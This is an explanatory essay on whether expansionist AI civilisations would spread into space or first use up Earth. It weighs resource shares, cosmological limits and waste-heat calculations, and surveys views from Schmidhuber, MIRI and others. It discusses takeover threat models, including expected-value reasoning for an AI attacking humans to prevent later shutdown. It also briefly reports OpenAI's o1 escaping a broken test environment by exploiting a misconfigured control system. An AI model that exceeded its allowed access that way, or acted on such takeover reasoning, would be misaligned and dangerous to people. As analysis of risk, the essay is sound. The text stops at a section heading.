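# Would expansionist AI civilisations fight over Earth or spread outward? Resources, distance and the timescale of conflict

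## The question and the scales involved

An expansionist civilisation is a society of humans, AIs or others that keeps claiming new matter and energy wherever it can reach them. Nobody has seen one, but physicists, philosophers and AI researchers have written a good deal about what one would do if it began on Earth. They disagree about where and when the first serious fighting would happen. Some expect a struggle over Earth and its surroundings. Others think there is so much unclaimed space that expanders would spread outward, delaying any major war for millions or billions of years.

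Suppose an AI civilisation and a human one both start on Earth, each with half of the planet's resources, and each wants as much matter and energy as it can get. The AIs could attack the humans for the other half, build rockets and leave, or do both. Attacking would at best double what they have, and the fighting would destroy some of those resources. The other seven planets hold about 446 times Earth's mass, and nearly all the Sun's light misses Earth, so leaving looks much better than conquest on those numbers. But the AIs can already reach the humans' half and can't yet reach Jupiter, and humans left in peace may become a stronger rival.

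*Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (Olson, 2015) models life filling the cosmos. The model covers any species able to send out fast, self-copying spacecraft, so AI is only one possible expander. An AI expansion could start by accident if someone switched on a self-improving system with a crude goal and too few safeguards, because the system would have no reason to stop at the edge of its home world. Such an AI would be misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from those its makers intended. Olson also argues that expanders matter even if they are rare, because civilisations that stay at home hold almost nothing and the few that expand end up with nearly all the resources there are.

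### Three separate conflicts

People often run together three disputes that have little in common except the word "war".

AIs and humans on Earth would be within range of each other's weapons from the start. Humans need Earth, with its air and sunlight, but AIs may not. Most of the argument here is about whether AIs with better prospects elsewhere would have any reason to harm people who are in the way.

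Rival powers within the Solar System might be two groups of AIs, or Earth and a Mars settlement that no longer takes its orders. The Moon is 384,400 km away on average, according to NASA, and a signal takes 2.6 seconds to get there and back. The round trip to Mars can take three-quarters of an hour. Each side could watch the other's industry grow and still hope to cripple it, which could be dangerous even if neither were short of anything.

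Mature civilisations born far apart would each have filled their own region before they met, and by then both might have technology close to the limits of physics. How long they would take to meet depends mostly on how rare such civilisations are.

An argument that works for one of these conflicts can fail for another. For example, the size of the Galaxy is good evidence that two civilisations born 10,000 light-years apart have room to spare, but weak evidence that an AI with factories on Earth will leave the land around them alone.

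### Shares and distances

Earth receives about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light. The planet blocks a disc of area πR², where R is its radius, while sunlight at Earth's distance d has spread over a sphere of area 4πd², so Earth's share is (R/2d)². The radius of 6,371 km and the distance of 149.6 million km come from NASA's *Mars Fact Sheet*, which lists Earth for comparison. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, uses the same figure for Earth's share in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* to work out what an AI would give up by sparing the planet.

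The Solar System's planets have a total mass of 2.67 × 10³⁰ grams, of which Earth accounts for 5.97 × 10²⁷, according to a University of Rochester list. NASA's *What is a light-year?* gives the distance to Proxima Centauri, the nearest star after the Sun, and a width of about 100,000 light-years for the Galaxy. A shorter NASA explainer, *What Is a Light-Year?*, puts the Galaxy's centre 26,000 light-years from Earth, so the far edge is about 76,000 light-years away. On the largest scale, the philosopher Toby Ord calculated how much of the cosmos anyone starting from Earth could ever affect in *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021).

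| Item | Share or distance | Two-way signal time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth's share of the mass of the eight planets | 0.22%, or 1 part in 447 | – | Sum of masses from University of Rochester |
| Earth's share of the Sun's light | 0.000000045%, or 1 part in 2.2 billion | – | MIRI; lengths from NASA |
| Moon | 384,400 km (average) | 2.6 seconds | NASA |
| Mars | 55.7 to 401.3 million km | 6 to 45 minutes | NASA |
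| Proxima Centauri | 4.25 light-years | 8.5 years | NASA |
| Far edge of the Galaxy | about 76,000 light-years | about 150,000 years | NASA and NASA |
| Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy | 2.5 million light-years | 5 million years | NASA |
| Edge of the reachable universe | 16.5 billion light-years | no reply can ever return | Ord |

The two shares at the top may understate Earth's value as a source of material. Jupiter alone is 71% of the planetary mass, and it is mostly hydrogen and helium at the bottom of a deep gravitational well. Its escape speed is 59.5 km/s against Earth's 11.2, so lifting a kilogram off Jupiter takes about 28 times the energy. If a builder wants rock and metal, the relevant total is the mass of Mercury, Venus, Earth and Mars, and Earth has half of it. But the January 2025 forum post *on eating the sun* points out that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass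 within four light-years. An expander that leaves the Solar System in search of matter is leaving the best supply for years of travel in any direction.

Energy gives a better sense of what there is to gain. The Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev ranked civilisations by the power they command, and Ord gives figures for the ranks. Humanity uses about 1.2 × 10¹³ watts. The sunlight that reaches Earth amounts to 2 × 10¹⁷ watts, the Sun's whole output to 4 × 10²⁶, and the starlight of the Milky Way to 4 × 10³⁷. A civilisation that commands the last of these is a galaxy-scale civilisation, or Kardashev type III (K3). Humanity could increase its energy use more than ten-thousandfold before it needed more than the sunlight reaching Earth, which is one reason why scarcity by itself need not cause an early war. But if energy use doubled every ten years, it would reach that limit in about 140 years.

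Signal times limit what a government can do. Someone on Earth can run a base on the Moon almost as if by telephone. A commander on Mars would have to make tactical decisions alone, though Earth could still set policy from week to week. Authorities at Proxima Centauri would have to handle a crisis for eight and a half years before an answer came back from Earth, and a question sent to the far edge of the Galaxy would go unanswered for about thirty times as long as writing has existed.

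### The reachable universe

Gravity holds the Milky Way together with 54 other galaxies in what astronomers call the Local Group. Beyond it space is expanding, and the expansion is speeding up. A probe sent to a distant galaxy has to cross a gap that widens during the trip, and for galaxies far enough away not even light can close it. The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) gives the standard name for this limit, the event horizon, and defines it as the distance light can travel from now until the end of the universe. The region inside is the reachable universe: everything that a probe leaving now at close to light speed could ever get to. (Ord's own term is the "affectable universe".)

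The calculation is short. Let a(t) be the size of space at time t relative to today, so that a = 1 now. On a map drawn to today's scale, light covers c/a(t) light-years each year, which is less and less as space grows. The furthest it can ever get is the sum of all those steps:

D = ∫ c dt / a(t), from now to the infinite future.

If space expanded at a steady or slowing rate, this sum would grow without limit and every galaxy would eventually be reachable. In the standard model of cosmology, lengths eventually double every 12 billion years, which makes the sum finite. If that rate applied from today, the sum would be 12/ln 2, or 17.3 billion light-years. Space is currently growing by a somewhat higher percentage each year, so Ord's full calculation gives a smaller figure of 16.5 billion light-years.

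About 20 billion galaxies lie inside that radius, less than 5% of those that astronomers can in principle observe. An older study, *A Map of the Universe*, found nearly the same boundary, at a redshift of 1.69 compared with Ord's 1.8. (Redshift measures how much the expansion of the universe has stretched a galaxy's light.) The study also estimated that our signals could reach about 2 × 10²¹ stars, which is within Ord's range.

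The boundary is 16.5 billion light-years away and closes in by about one light-year per year. Volume is proportional to the cube of the radius, so the share lost each year is 3 divided by 16.5 billion, or about one part in 5 billion. This is roughly three galaxies a year. A delay of a million years reduces the total by 0.02%, 100 million years by about 2%, and a billion years by about 20%. After some 150 billion years, only the Local Group is left.

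Olson thinks this is a reason to hurry, at least for a civilisation that wants to coordinate resources on a scale larger than a cluster of galaxies. Ord disagrees, and the arithmetic supports him. Waiting a year is worthwhile if it improves the chance of success by one part in 5 billion. Travel speed matters far more than an early start, because a probe moving at a fraction F of light speed can reach only F³ of the volume it could reach at light speed. At a tenth of light speed, it can reach only a thousandth of the galaxies. Raising the top speed from 50% to 51% of light speed adds 6% to the reachable volume, enough to justify a wait of some 300 million years.

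The expansion of space gives an AI civilisation little reason to leave Earth rather than fight over it first. A civilisation that valued every galaxy would lose about thirty of them during a ten-year war, but that is only one part in 500 million of what it could reach. If winning raised its chance of keeping the rest by even 1%, a war of up to 50 million years would be worth the loss. If there is a race to leave, it is therefore caused by rivals rather than by the expansion of space.

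These figures assume that dark energy, the unexplained property of empty space behind the acceleration, stays constant, which is now in some doubt. *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, 2026) reports that the first three years of data from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument, a survey of almost 50 million galaxies, show signs that the acceleration is weakening. The survey team put the odds of a fluke at 1 in 50,000, but the Cambridge cosmologist George Efstathiou thinks it more likely that the team has misread its data. *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) reports that a different survey has also ended with results that do not quite fit the standard model.

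The effect of a change in dark energy depends on w, its pressure divided by its energy density, which is −1 if dark energy is constant. Ord finds that for any value between −1 and −1/3, the picture stays roughly the same, with a finite number of galaxies in reach. Above −1/3, the limit disappears. Fading dark energy would then enlarge the reachable region and make the yearly loss a smaller share of it, which strengthens the case that there is no hurry. The exception is a universe that stops expanding and collapses, which Schilling treats as a remote possibility.

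### Terms

A self-replicating probe is a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from material it finds at its destination. Its makers need to build only the first probe and write its instructions. After 37 doublings there would be 137 billion probes, more than the 100 billion stars at the low end of NASA's estimate for the Galaxy, so travel time rather than manufacturing would limit how fast the probes spread.

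A Dyson swarm is a very large number of solar collectors that orbit a star and capture much of its light. A complete swarm around the Sun would supply about thirty trillion times the power humanity uses now. It would also leave Earth dark unless its owners kept a gap open.

An outpost is a distant settlement or machine base that can survive and grow without supplies from home. A civilisation with many outposts is hard to wipe out but also hard to govern. Ord warns that war or ideology in one place could spread to the others for as long as they can reach each other.

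The balance of offence and defence compares the resources needed to take something with those needed to hold it. A setting is defence-dominant if holding takes much less. Olson's model assumes that a more advanced civilisation will never retake a settled region, on the grounds that every expander has already reached the limits of technology. This rules out an attacker with better weapons, but not one that has more weapons or arrives without warning.

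### Five views

Some people, including many who want AI to develop as fast as possible, think AIs would spread outward and leave Earth alone because almost everything worth having is elsewhere. MIRI and others argue instead that expansion would begin by using up Earth, because it is close and an indifferent AI would have no reason to spare it. A third group expects fear of a rival's growing power to cause war, however much empty space there is to share. Others think settled space would stay peaceful because attacking across great distances takes a lot of resources and gives defenders time to prepare. Still others think spreading out would cause more war by creating many independent powers that cannot supervise one another or enforce agreements.

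## The case that AIs would spread outward and leave Earth alone

The best-known holder of this view is Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist whose group developed long short-term memory, a neural network that phone makers used for speech recognition. In *Annotated history of modern AI and deep neural networks*, Schmidhuber (2022) describes space as hostile to humans but friendly to suitably designed robots. He expects AIs to build huge numbers of self-copying factories in the asteroid belt and transform the Solar System from there. They would then transform the Galaxy within a few hundred thousand years and the rest of the reachable universe within tens of billions. In *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he again told a Spanish audience that AIs will go where most of the matter and energy is, "and that's not our little tiny biosphere".

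Schmidhuber's main evidence is that the rest of the Solar System gets 2 billion times more solar energy than Earth, a figure he gave in *Juergen Schmidhuber*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast. This is consistent with Earth's share of one part in 2.2 billion, calculated earlier. He also argues that AIs that stay behind "won't have an impact", because those that leave can build more and bigger AIs. Suppose only 1% of AIs leave, but their numbers double every ten years while the number that stay remains constant. The emigrants would be in the majority after about 67 years. This is a good reason to think that most AIs would eventually live away from Earth. But humans would have to live with the AIs that stay, and the argument isn't evidence of how those would behave.

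Schmidhuber's timetable is hard to believe. According to TelecomTV's *Moonshot* (2017), he expects the spread to start this century, and Futurism's *AI Will Colonize the Galaxy by the 2050s* reports a 2016 talk in which he forecast trillions of robot factories in the asteroid belt by 2050. Nobody has built one yet. Even if one were running today, reaching a trillion by 2050 would take forty doublings, or one about every seven months.

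Accelerationists, who want AI to develop as fast as possible, argue that if AIs will leave for space anyway, people on Earth have little to fear and holding AI back only delays the spread of intelligence. Mindplex's *Cosmists and Terrans in space* makes a related case from cosmism, a movement that hopes to see minds fill the universe. It predicts that superintelligent AI will take over in the long run, spread to the stars and partly merge with humans, until nobody sees much difference between the two. It asks readers to think of these AIs as descendants. This promises humans less than Schmidhuber does, since he expects AIs to ignore people rather than take over.

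### Why they might leave people alone

Abundant resources elsewhere would not protect anyone from an AI that wished them harm, so Schmidhuber also describes what AIs would care about. He expects them to be curious, like scientists. At first, life and their own origins would fascinate them, and he argues that this would motivate them to protect life, according to the description of his 2025 interview *Jurgen Schmidhuber on Humans co-existing with AIs*. Once they understood life, they would lose interest in it, and he told Fridman that humans would then have "protection through lack of interest".

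Asked in BCG's *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence* whether people should be afraid, the interviewee answered that most beings care mainly about their own kind. He said that politicians follow other politicians, frogs follow other frogs, and superintelligent AIs would follow other superintelligent AIs. He added that humans are smarter than ants but have not set out to kill them all.

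These two kinds of protection come at different times, and the later one is much weaker. People who have no interest in ants still pave over their nests. Ants survive because they are tiny, numerous and able to live almost anywhere, whereas humans need farmland and a narrow range of temperatures.

Schmidhuber also expects a great variety of AIs, and some may not share the curiosity his argument relies on. In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, he concedes that many users will give AIs goals that partly conflict with those of humans, and that physics and the supply of resources will determine which goals prevail. His 2017 essay for Scientific American, *Falling Walls*, predicts "intense competition" among AIs as well as collaboration. If trillions of kinds of AI are competing, Earth will be left alone only if none of them has a use for it.

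### Planets and asteroids as sites for machines

Machines need no air, food or living soil, so much of what makes Earth valuable to humans is worth little to them. A writer named Platt, in a passage reproduced by Elon University, notes that robots can also work in zero gravity and are easy to shield from radiation. He adds that the asteroid belt would have no rules on pollution, noise or safety. archeon (2023), in *AI and Planet Earth are incompatible*, lists water, weather and strong gravity as Earth's drawbacks, and picks the Moon as the site of an AI's first giant computer.

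Gravity is the easiest of these to put a number on. The energy needed to take a kilogram from the surface of a body to far away is GM/R, where G is the gravitational constant, M the body's mass and R its radius. For Earth this is 63 megajoules, or about 17 kilowatt-hours. For an asteroid one kilometre across, with a density of 2,000 kg per cubic metre, it is only 0.14 joules, enough to raise the same kilogram about a centimetre and a half on Earth. Removing a kilogram from Earth therefore takes roughly 450 million times as much energy as removing one from the asteroid.

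In practice, the asteroid's energy advantage over Earth is much smaller. A kilogram that leaves an asteroid is still orbiting the Sun and may be far from where it is needed. Sending it from the middle of the belt towards Earth's orbit takes a change in speed of about 4.8 km/s, or 12 megajoules, which cuts the advantage to a factor of five. A factory that uses the material on the spot doesn't need this energy. The 63 megajoules needed to lift a kilogram out of Earth's gravity is also modest by industrial standards, since smelting a kilogram of aluminium takes about 50. Launches from Earth are expensive because rockets have to carry so much fuel and hardware, and Earth's gravity might matter little to a civilisation with better launchers.

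| Site | Energy to lift 1 kg away | Average sunlight per square metre | Main drawbacks for machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth's surface | 63 megajoules | about 190 watts | Water, weather, strong gravity |
| Moon's surface | 2.8 megajoules | about 430 watts at the equator | Two-week nights, large swings in temperature |
| 1 km asteroid in the middle of the belt | 0.14 joules | about 190 watts | Weak sunlight, great distance from other industry |
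| Open space at Earth's distance from the Sun | – | about 1,360 watts | No materials |

The asteroid belt is a mediocre place for solar power. Sunlight there is about a seventh as strong as it is near Earth, so even a panel in constant sunlight would receive no more light than an average patch of ground on Earth of the same size. The best arrangement would be to move asteroid or lunar material to collectors nearer the Sun, though transporting it would take energy.

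archeon is also too quick to dismiss water. Chip factories use large amounts of it in very pure form, and many of Earth's richest ores exist because hot water concentrated the metals in them. Air and water carry heat away as well, while a machine in a vacuum can get rid of it only by radiating it. A reader replied to archeon that the Moon's temperature swings are bad for silicon. archeon agreed, but would still swap Earth's problems for that one. The swap makes sense for a large industry that already knows how to build in a vacuum. For one that is just starting, Earth has more of what it needs close together.

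### What a war for Earth could gain

The view also depends on an AI having more to lose from a war than it could win. Suppose the AI can already reach the rest of the Solar System, and count the value of all that as 1. Earth is worth a further s. A war for Earth would succeed with probability 1 − q and otherwise cost the AI everything. Fighting is better than leaving Earth alone only if

(1 − q)(1 + s) > 1,

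which for small values means that q must be less than s. If the AI measures value in sunlight, s is one in 2.2 billion, and no real war is that safe. If it measures value in planetary mass, s is one in 446, and a war with a 99.9% chance of success would be worth fighting. If it can use only the rock and metal of the four inner planets, s is about 1, because Earth has as much as the other three together. Then anything better than even odds would do. So the claim that Earth is a tiny prize is far stronger for energy than for building material.

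The calculation also assumes that an AI which leaves humans in peace is safe from them. Let r be the chance that they later stop or destroy it. The AI then has to compare (1 − q)(1 + s) with 1 − r. When s is tiny, fighting is better whenever q is less than r, and the value of Earth has almost no effect on the decision. Earth's small value therefore removes the motive to fight for its resources, but the AI could still attack out of fear of what humans might do later. Spreading out can make it riskier to attack either side, because a surviving base can strike back. Janne Korhonen uses this reasoning about deterrence between stars.

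Sparing Earth would also take very little goodwill, because an AI would lose so little by it. Many people in rich countries want wild chimpanzees to survive, though few would give up much for them. An AI that cared about humans to the same small degree could leave Earth as a reserve and take nearly everything else. It would have to leave a gap in any Dyson swarm so that sunlight could reach Earth, losing about one two-billionth of the Sun's light. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky replies that an AI that cares nothing for humans has no reason to give up even that.

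### The argument from biology

Some defenders of this view argue from evolutionary biology and game theory that groups with different aims and some power to hurt each other rarely fight to extinction, and usually end up cooperating with, avoiding or ignoring each other. Ethiopian wolves walk among gelada monkeys without attacking the young, and zoologists think the monkeys help the wolves find rodents. Humans protect bees because bees pollinate crops. Most people ignore plankton. A diver who meets jellyfish will usually swim somewhere else, since killing them all would take far more effort.

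On this argument, AIs need not be different just because they are more capable. Greater ability makes it easier to wipe out humans, but also easier to avoid them or trade with them. An AI that needed electricity could seize the power grid and face years of sabotage, or it could build a better source of its own or share the grid to keep the peace. Humans might have traded with ants long ago if the two could talk, and AIs can talk to humans.

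The argument shows that conflicting goals are not enough to predict an attack. But it relies on the fact that most pairs of species live peacefully. They do so because they hardly compete, so we can infer little from them about two parties that want the same land and power. A better comparison is with animals whose habitat humans want. Rainforest species, for example, have suffered badly although few people wished them any harm.

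Cooperation can end when the stronger side finds a cheaper substitute, as happened when engines replaced horses. The stronger side avoids the weaker partly because the weaker can hit back, and that threat would matter less as AIs grew stronger. As humans have become more powerful over the centuries, both exterminating other species and avoiding them have become easier, and extinctions have become more common.

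### Expansion that nobody would notice

In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026), Sergey Ivliev, an independent researcher, describes how AIs might spread while disturbing very little. He is trying to explain the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that nobody has found a trace of other civilisations even though the Galaxy is old enough for them to have crossed it many times. His answer is that no old, stable civilisation within reach of the Solar System ever built an industry in space that could run and extend itself. He argues that any civilisation with such an industry could easily send out small, quiet machines, and that at least some would.

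Ivliev's threshold has six parts:

- AI that can plan and manage work off the planet without constant supervision
- robots that can build, maintain and partly repair things
- the means to turn local ice, metal and soil into supplies
- factories that can make at least some critical components
- computers that can run for centuries on local energy
- launchers that can send probes to nearby stars with a fair chance of arrival

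Partial copying, spare parts and repair would be enough, without perfect self-replication. Humanity has early versions of some of these abilities but no off-planet system that can keep going without supplies from Earth. Ivliev guesses that the threshold is 50 to 200 years away but calls this only a rule of thumb.

His calculation starts with a 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1% of light speed, which has a kinetic energy of 4.5 × 10¹³ joules (12.5 gigawatt-hours). A perfect solar collector of one square kilometre near Earth would gather that much energy in about nine hours. The probe would cover 100 light-years in 10,000 years and cross the Galaxy in about 10 million. One launch a year for 10,000 years would reach each of the roughly 10,000 star systems within 100 light-years. If every successful probe produced two or three more, there would be between a million and a billion sites within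 a few million years.

Ivliev argues that a civilisation should spread outward because backup copies elsewhere would protect it from disaster and take little energy. Let V be the value a civilisation puts on its own survival and knowledge, p the chance per billion years of a disaster that destroys everything in one place, and c the share of its energy budget that a backup programme would use. The programme is worthwhile if pV > c. Because c is so small, almost any concern for the future is enough to justify it. Ivliev is answering the astrophysicist Sergey Popov, who thinks rational AIs would see large-scale expansion as a matter of prestige and drop it.

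The formula leaves out the probability, b, that the backups work. Including it changes the condition to bpV > c, but nobody knows b, because nobody has made a 10-kilogram package that can start an industry on an alien asteroid. The energy figure covers only the probe's motion, not engine losses or slowing down on arrival. Ivliev also assumes that the home civilisation can shut down any site that misbehaves, but an order to a site 100 light-years away takes a century to arrive. Observation can't yet settle the matter either, since finding no giant alien structures wouldn't show whether quiet probes were common or absent.

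Even if Ivliev is right about the probes, Earth might not benefit. His plan lets a civilisation keep most of its activity at home and devote a tiny fraction to backups elsewhere. An AI built on Earth could follow that plan exactly, sparing living worlds around other stars, while covering Earth in factories.

### The first factories

Any AI that wants to leave Earth has to start with the industry it can reach, nearly all of which is on Earth today. Centauri Dreams (2017) describes a plan by Philip Metzger and colleagues to build a robotic economy in space within a few decades, with little launched from Earth. The plan still begins with rockets carrying "seed factories" of nearly self-replicating robots to the Moon. Ivliev mentions Terafab, a chip project that SpaceX, Tesla and xAI announced in March 2026. About 80% of its output is meant for orbit, but the factory would be in Austin, Texas.

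Hiroshi Yamakawa used large language models to judge how hard it would be for AI systems to sustain themselves without people. He concluded that it could take more than a century with the technology of the time, but that human help could shorten this greatly. Language models' estimates are weak evidence for a date, and AI has improved since. But if he is even roughly right about human help, an early AI would have a practical reason to stay on good terms with people, at least until it no longer needed them.

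Cost also keeps early industry on Earth. In Astronomy's *Made in space*, Angel Abbud-Madrid of the Center for Space Resources at Mines recalls that experts had looked at bringing asteroid metals to Earth and found it unprofitable. Factories on Earth can get metal more cheaply from Earth's mines, so space has the advantage only for industry that is already there.

How much this matters to humans depends on the size of the seed, the machinery an AI would need to start an independent industry in space. Lifting a million tonnes out of Earth's gravity takes 6.3 × 10¹⁶ joules, a little under an hour of humanity's energy use, or just under four days at 1% efficiency. If a million tonnes of machinery were enough, an AI could leave without doing much damage. If it first had to build a new economy of mines, chip plants and power stations, it would compete with people for land and electricity for years.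 The physicist Stephen Hawking described this kind of competition in the Future of Life Institute's *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*, saying that an AI seeking resources for some other goal could cause problems for the humans who lose theirs.

A small seed would not guarantee that Earth is left alone permanently either. The asteroid belt has about 1/2,500 of Earth's mass. An industry that had used up the belt would need as much material as Earth contains after about eleven more doublings.

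## The case that expansion would begin by using up Earth

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Eliezer Yudkowsky agree with Schmidhuber that a powerful AI would go into space, but they expect it to use up Earth on the way. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI far more capable than people would probably kill everyone, even without hating anyone, if companies built it with anything like today's methods. Soares said on the podcast The Great Simplification (2025) that most goals are easier to achieve in a transformed world, and that people could survive very few of the possible transformations.

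*Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, an online supplement to the book, answers the claim that space has room for everyone. It argues that an AI can take Earth's resources as well as those elsewhere. It compares this with the way people have endangered chimpanzees without meaning to. People already had plenty of land when they cleared the forests where chimpanzees live, but they wanted that land and its timber too.

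In the earlier calculation, a war for Earth was worthwhile only if the chance of disaster, q, was below Earth's relative value, s. Soares and Yudkowsky assume an AI so far ahead of people that q is practically zero. Then any s above zero is enough, whether Earth is worth a hundredth of the rest or a billionth. This assumption is far more demanding if the AI wants only sunlight than if it wants rock and metal, because s is much smaller for sunlight.

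Soares applies the same reasoning to energy in *But why would the AI kill us?*, a post about an AI that is completely indifferent to people. He thinks the energy in living things should be compared with the energy it takes to collect them. Some people compare it with the energy in the Sun instead, and conclude that an AI wouldn't bother with living things. But if burning a forest yields more energy than cutting it down takes, an AI that wants energy has a reason to burn it, however much sunlight it also has. He recalls from an old calculation that a square metre of living matter holds about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area.

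That is about right for land. Living things contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon, nearly all of it on land, and burning them would release roughly 2 × 10²² joules. This is about 130 megajoules per square metre of land, or eight days of average sunlight. But the total equals only two or three days of the sunlight that reaches Earth's whole surface. This energy could help an industry grow at the very start but would hardly matter afterwards.

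Soares also argues that Earth would freeze if an AI enclosed the Sun in a Dyson swarm, and that an AI might kill people to stop them from building a rival. Either could happen even if the AI had no use for people's bodies or land.

### Why a small cost may still be too much

In the MIRI essay on sunlight, Yudkowsky compares Earth's share of the Sun's light, about 4.5 parts in ten billion, to the same share of a billionaire's wealth. For Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, who had about $170 billion, that share is $77. Arnault could easily afford to give a stranger $77, but that isn't a reason to do it. An AI would likewise need some reason to want people alive, which the size of the Solar System doesn't provide.

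Arnault is an awkward example because he has given large sums to charity, so anyone who inferred from his wealth that he would spare something for others would have been right. People on Earth would also be asking to keep what they already have, which most of us find harder to refuse than a request for a gift. Yudkowsky replies that he meant only that Arnault spends money on things he cares about, and that wealth alone won't make him spend even a little on anything else.

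I think the narrow point is correct, and it means the size of space matters very little to whether an AI would keep people alive. Yudkowsky notes that eight billion human bodies run on about 800 gigawatts, or 100 watts each. That is one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Farming would need perhaps a hundred times more, because crops turn only about 1% of sunlight into food, but that is still a small fraction of the sunlight. So an AI that wanted people to live could keep them alive without any resources from the rest of the Solar System.

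The argument also depends on the AI wanting even the last two-billionth of the Sun's light. Yudkowsky expects companies to produce such an AI, because they make money from AIs that keep trying when a problem is hard. In his view, a company whose AI was content with one solar panel and left people alone would consider it a failed product and build another. His example of persistence is a hacking test that OpenAI gave its o1 model in 2024. The computer that o1 was supposed to break into had failed to start. The model searched the network, found a badly configured control system, and used it to start a new copy of the target with a command that printed the answer.

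The o1 episode is better evidence of persistence than of an unlimited desire for resources, since the model had a limited goal and was finished once it had the answer. The book's supplement argues separately that although one power station might satisfy many of an AI's goals, a single open-ended goal would be enough to make it want more. Even an AI that only wanted to paint one car red could spend extra energy checking that the car was red and preventing anyone from repainting it. This makes it likely that a capable AI would have some use for Earth, but it doesn't show how much the AI would value that use, which Christiano's reply, below, depends on.

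### Curiosity and trade

Schmidhuber expects curiosity to protect people, at least for a while. Soares and Yudkowsky answer in *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?* that a curious AI could find more interesting things to do with the same matter and energy. If it did want a record of humanity, it could store brains or brain scans. It might even sell copies to aliens millions of years later. Soares and Yudkowsky consider this the most plausible way for people to live on after such an AI takes over, but not a happy one.

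*Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution* makes the general case using an AI that loves symmetry. People are fairly symmetrical and make many symmetrical things, such as wheels, but a factory could turn the same atoms into far more symmetrical objects. Even if the AI's idea of symmetry required human bodies, it would do better to breed the most symmetrical people and keep them on few resources, much as farmers do with chickens. The paper argues that an AI will treat people well only if it cares about people, and that caring about truth or beauty is not enough.

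Trade might still give an AI a selfish reason to keep people alive. Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, considers an AI that wants only paperclips and is too strong for people to punish. If several such AIs compete and people can move between them, an AI that steals everything will drive its people away. A single AI that rules everyone would still gain from leaving them something, provided it is patient, because ruined people produce less for it to take. People could also refuse to produce more than they need to survive unless the AI paid in advance, since it can't steal goods they haven't made yet. Thompson finds that the worst outcome occurs only if people can neither punish the AI nor leave, and the AI disregards the future.

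Yudkowsky doubts that trade would help for long. David Ricardo showed that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs 26 hours of work to make the hot dogs and buns it wants, and Sylvania needs 50. If they trade, they need only 25 and 45. But Ricardo's result assumes that both countries go on existing. Freedonia might gain more by taking Sylvania's land, just as owners sent horses to slaughter once the animals' work was worth less than their hay.

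Thompson's mechanisms work only while people produce more value for the AI than it could produce with the land, water and energy they use. This is probably true of an early AI that depends on human miners and technicians. Once it has robots that do the same work with fewer resources, its patience no longer helps people, because a patient AI would replace them and collect the larger income indefinitely.

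### How industry could overheat the planet

People could die long before an AI blocked the Sun or took the planet apart, because nearly all the energy an industry uses ends up as heat. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, calculate how much a planet warms as its inhabitants use more energy. Their formula can be used to estimate how far an industry could grow on Earth before its heat became dangerous.

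Humanity used 1.8 × 10⁵ terawatt-hours of energy in 2022, an average of about 2 × 10¹³ watts, which is somewhat more than the figure from Ord used earlier. Spread over the whole surface of Earth, the resulting heat comes to 0.04 watts per square metre. The greenhouse gases people have added to the air have a warming effect of 2.7 watts per square metre, so direct heating from energy use is negligible today.

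About 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight reaches Earth, which reflects 30% and absorbs the remaining 1.2 × 10¹⁷. Nine doublings would multiply human energy use by 512, to 1.0 × 10¹⁶ watts, or 8.5% of the absorbed sunlight.

The planet then has to get rid of 8.5% more heat. The heat it radiates is proportional to the fourth power of its temperature, measured from absolute zero, so the new temperature is

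T = T₀ × (1 + 0.085)^(1/4).

Earth's average surface temperature, T₀, is about 288 kelvin (15°C). Adding heat equal to 8.5% of absorbed sunlight multiplies T₀ by the fourth root of 1.085, which is 1.0207. The new temperature, T, is 294 kelvin, a warming of 6 degrees. Another quarter of a doubling would bring the added heat to 10% of absorbed sunlight and the warming to nearly 7 degrees.

| Doublings of today's energy use | Power in watts | Share of absorbed sunlight | Warming before feedbacks |
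|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 × 10¹³ | 0.02% | 0.01°C |
| 6 | 1.3 × 10¹⁵ | 1.1% | 0.8°C |
| 9 | 1.0 × 10¹⁶ | 8.5% | 6°C |
| 10 | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ | 17% | 12°C |
| 12 | 8.2 × 10¹⁶ | 68% | 40°C |
| 14 | 3.3 × 10¹⁷ | 270% | 112°C |

These figures leave out feedbacks, such as the extra water vapour that warm air holds. Balbi and Lingam compared their formula with detailed climate simulations of a much smaller amount of heating. The formula gave 0.36 degrees of warming and the simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54, so the real warming would probably be higher than in the table.

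Six degrees of warming would severely damage farming but might not kill everyone. Three more doublings would raise the average temperature to 55°C, and people could then survive only in cooled shelters. At fourteen doublings, the surface would be hot enough to boil water. Some AI researchers mean this literally when they talk about AIs boiling the oceans.

An industry run by AIs and robots that doubled in size every year would complete nine doublings in nine years, compared with about 630 years at 1% annual growth. People would have little time to adapt, and the damage would be a by-product of growth, like chimpanzees' loss of forests to human expansion.

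Solar power on the ground would add much less heat, because most of the sunlight that panels capture would have warmed the planet anyway. By Balbi and Lingam's formula, perfectly black panels on ground of average brightness add heat equal to only 30% of the energy they absorb. But average sunlight at the surface is about 190 watts per square metre, so even panels that converted all of it would have to cover more than a third of Earth's land to supply 1.0 × 10¹⁶ watts. At 25% efficiency, they would need more land than Earth has.

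Factories in space don't heat Earth, so the danger depends on how many times industry doubles on the ground before most of the growth moves elsewhere. After five doublings, people would hardly notice the heat, though they might well notice the mining. An AI indifferent to people would have no reason to move early to protect them, but it might do so because its own machines need cooling.

### The price of sparing Earth

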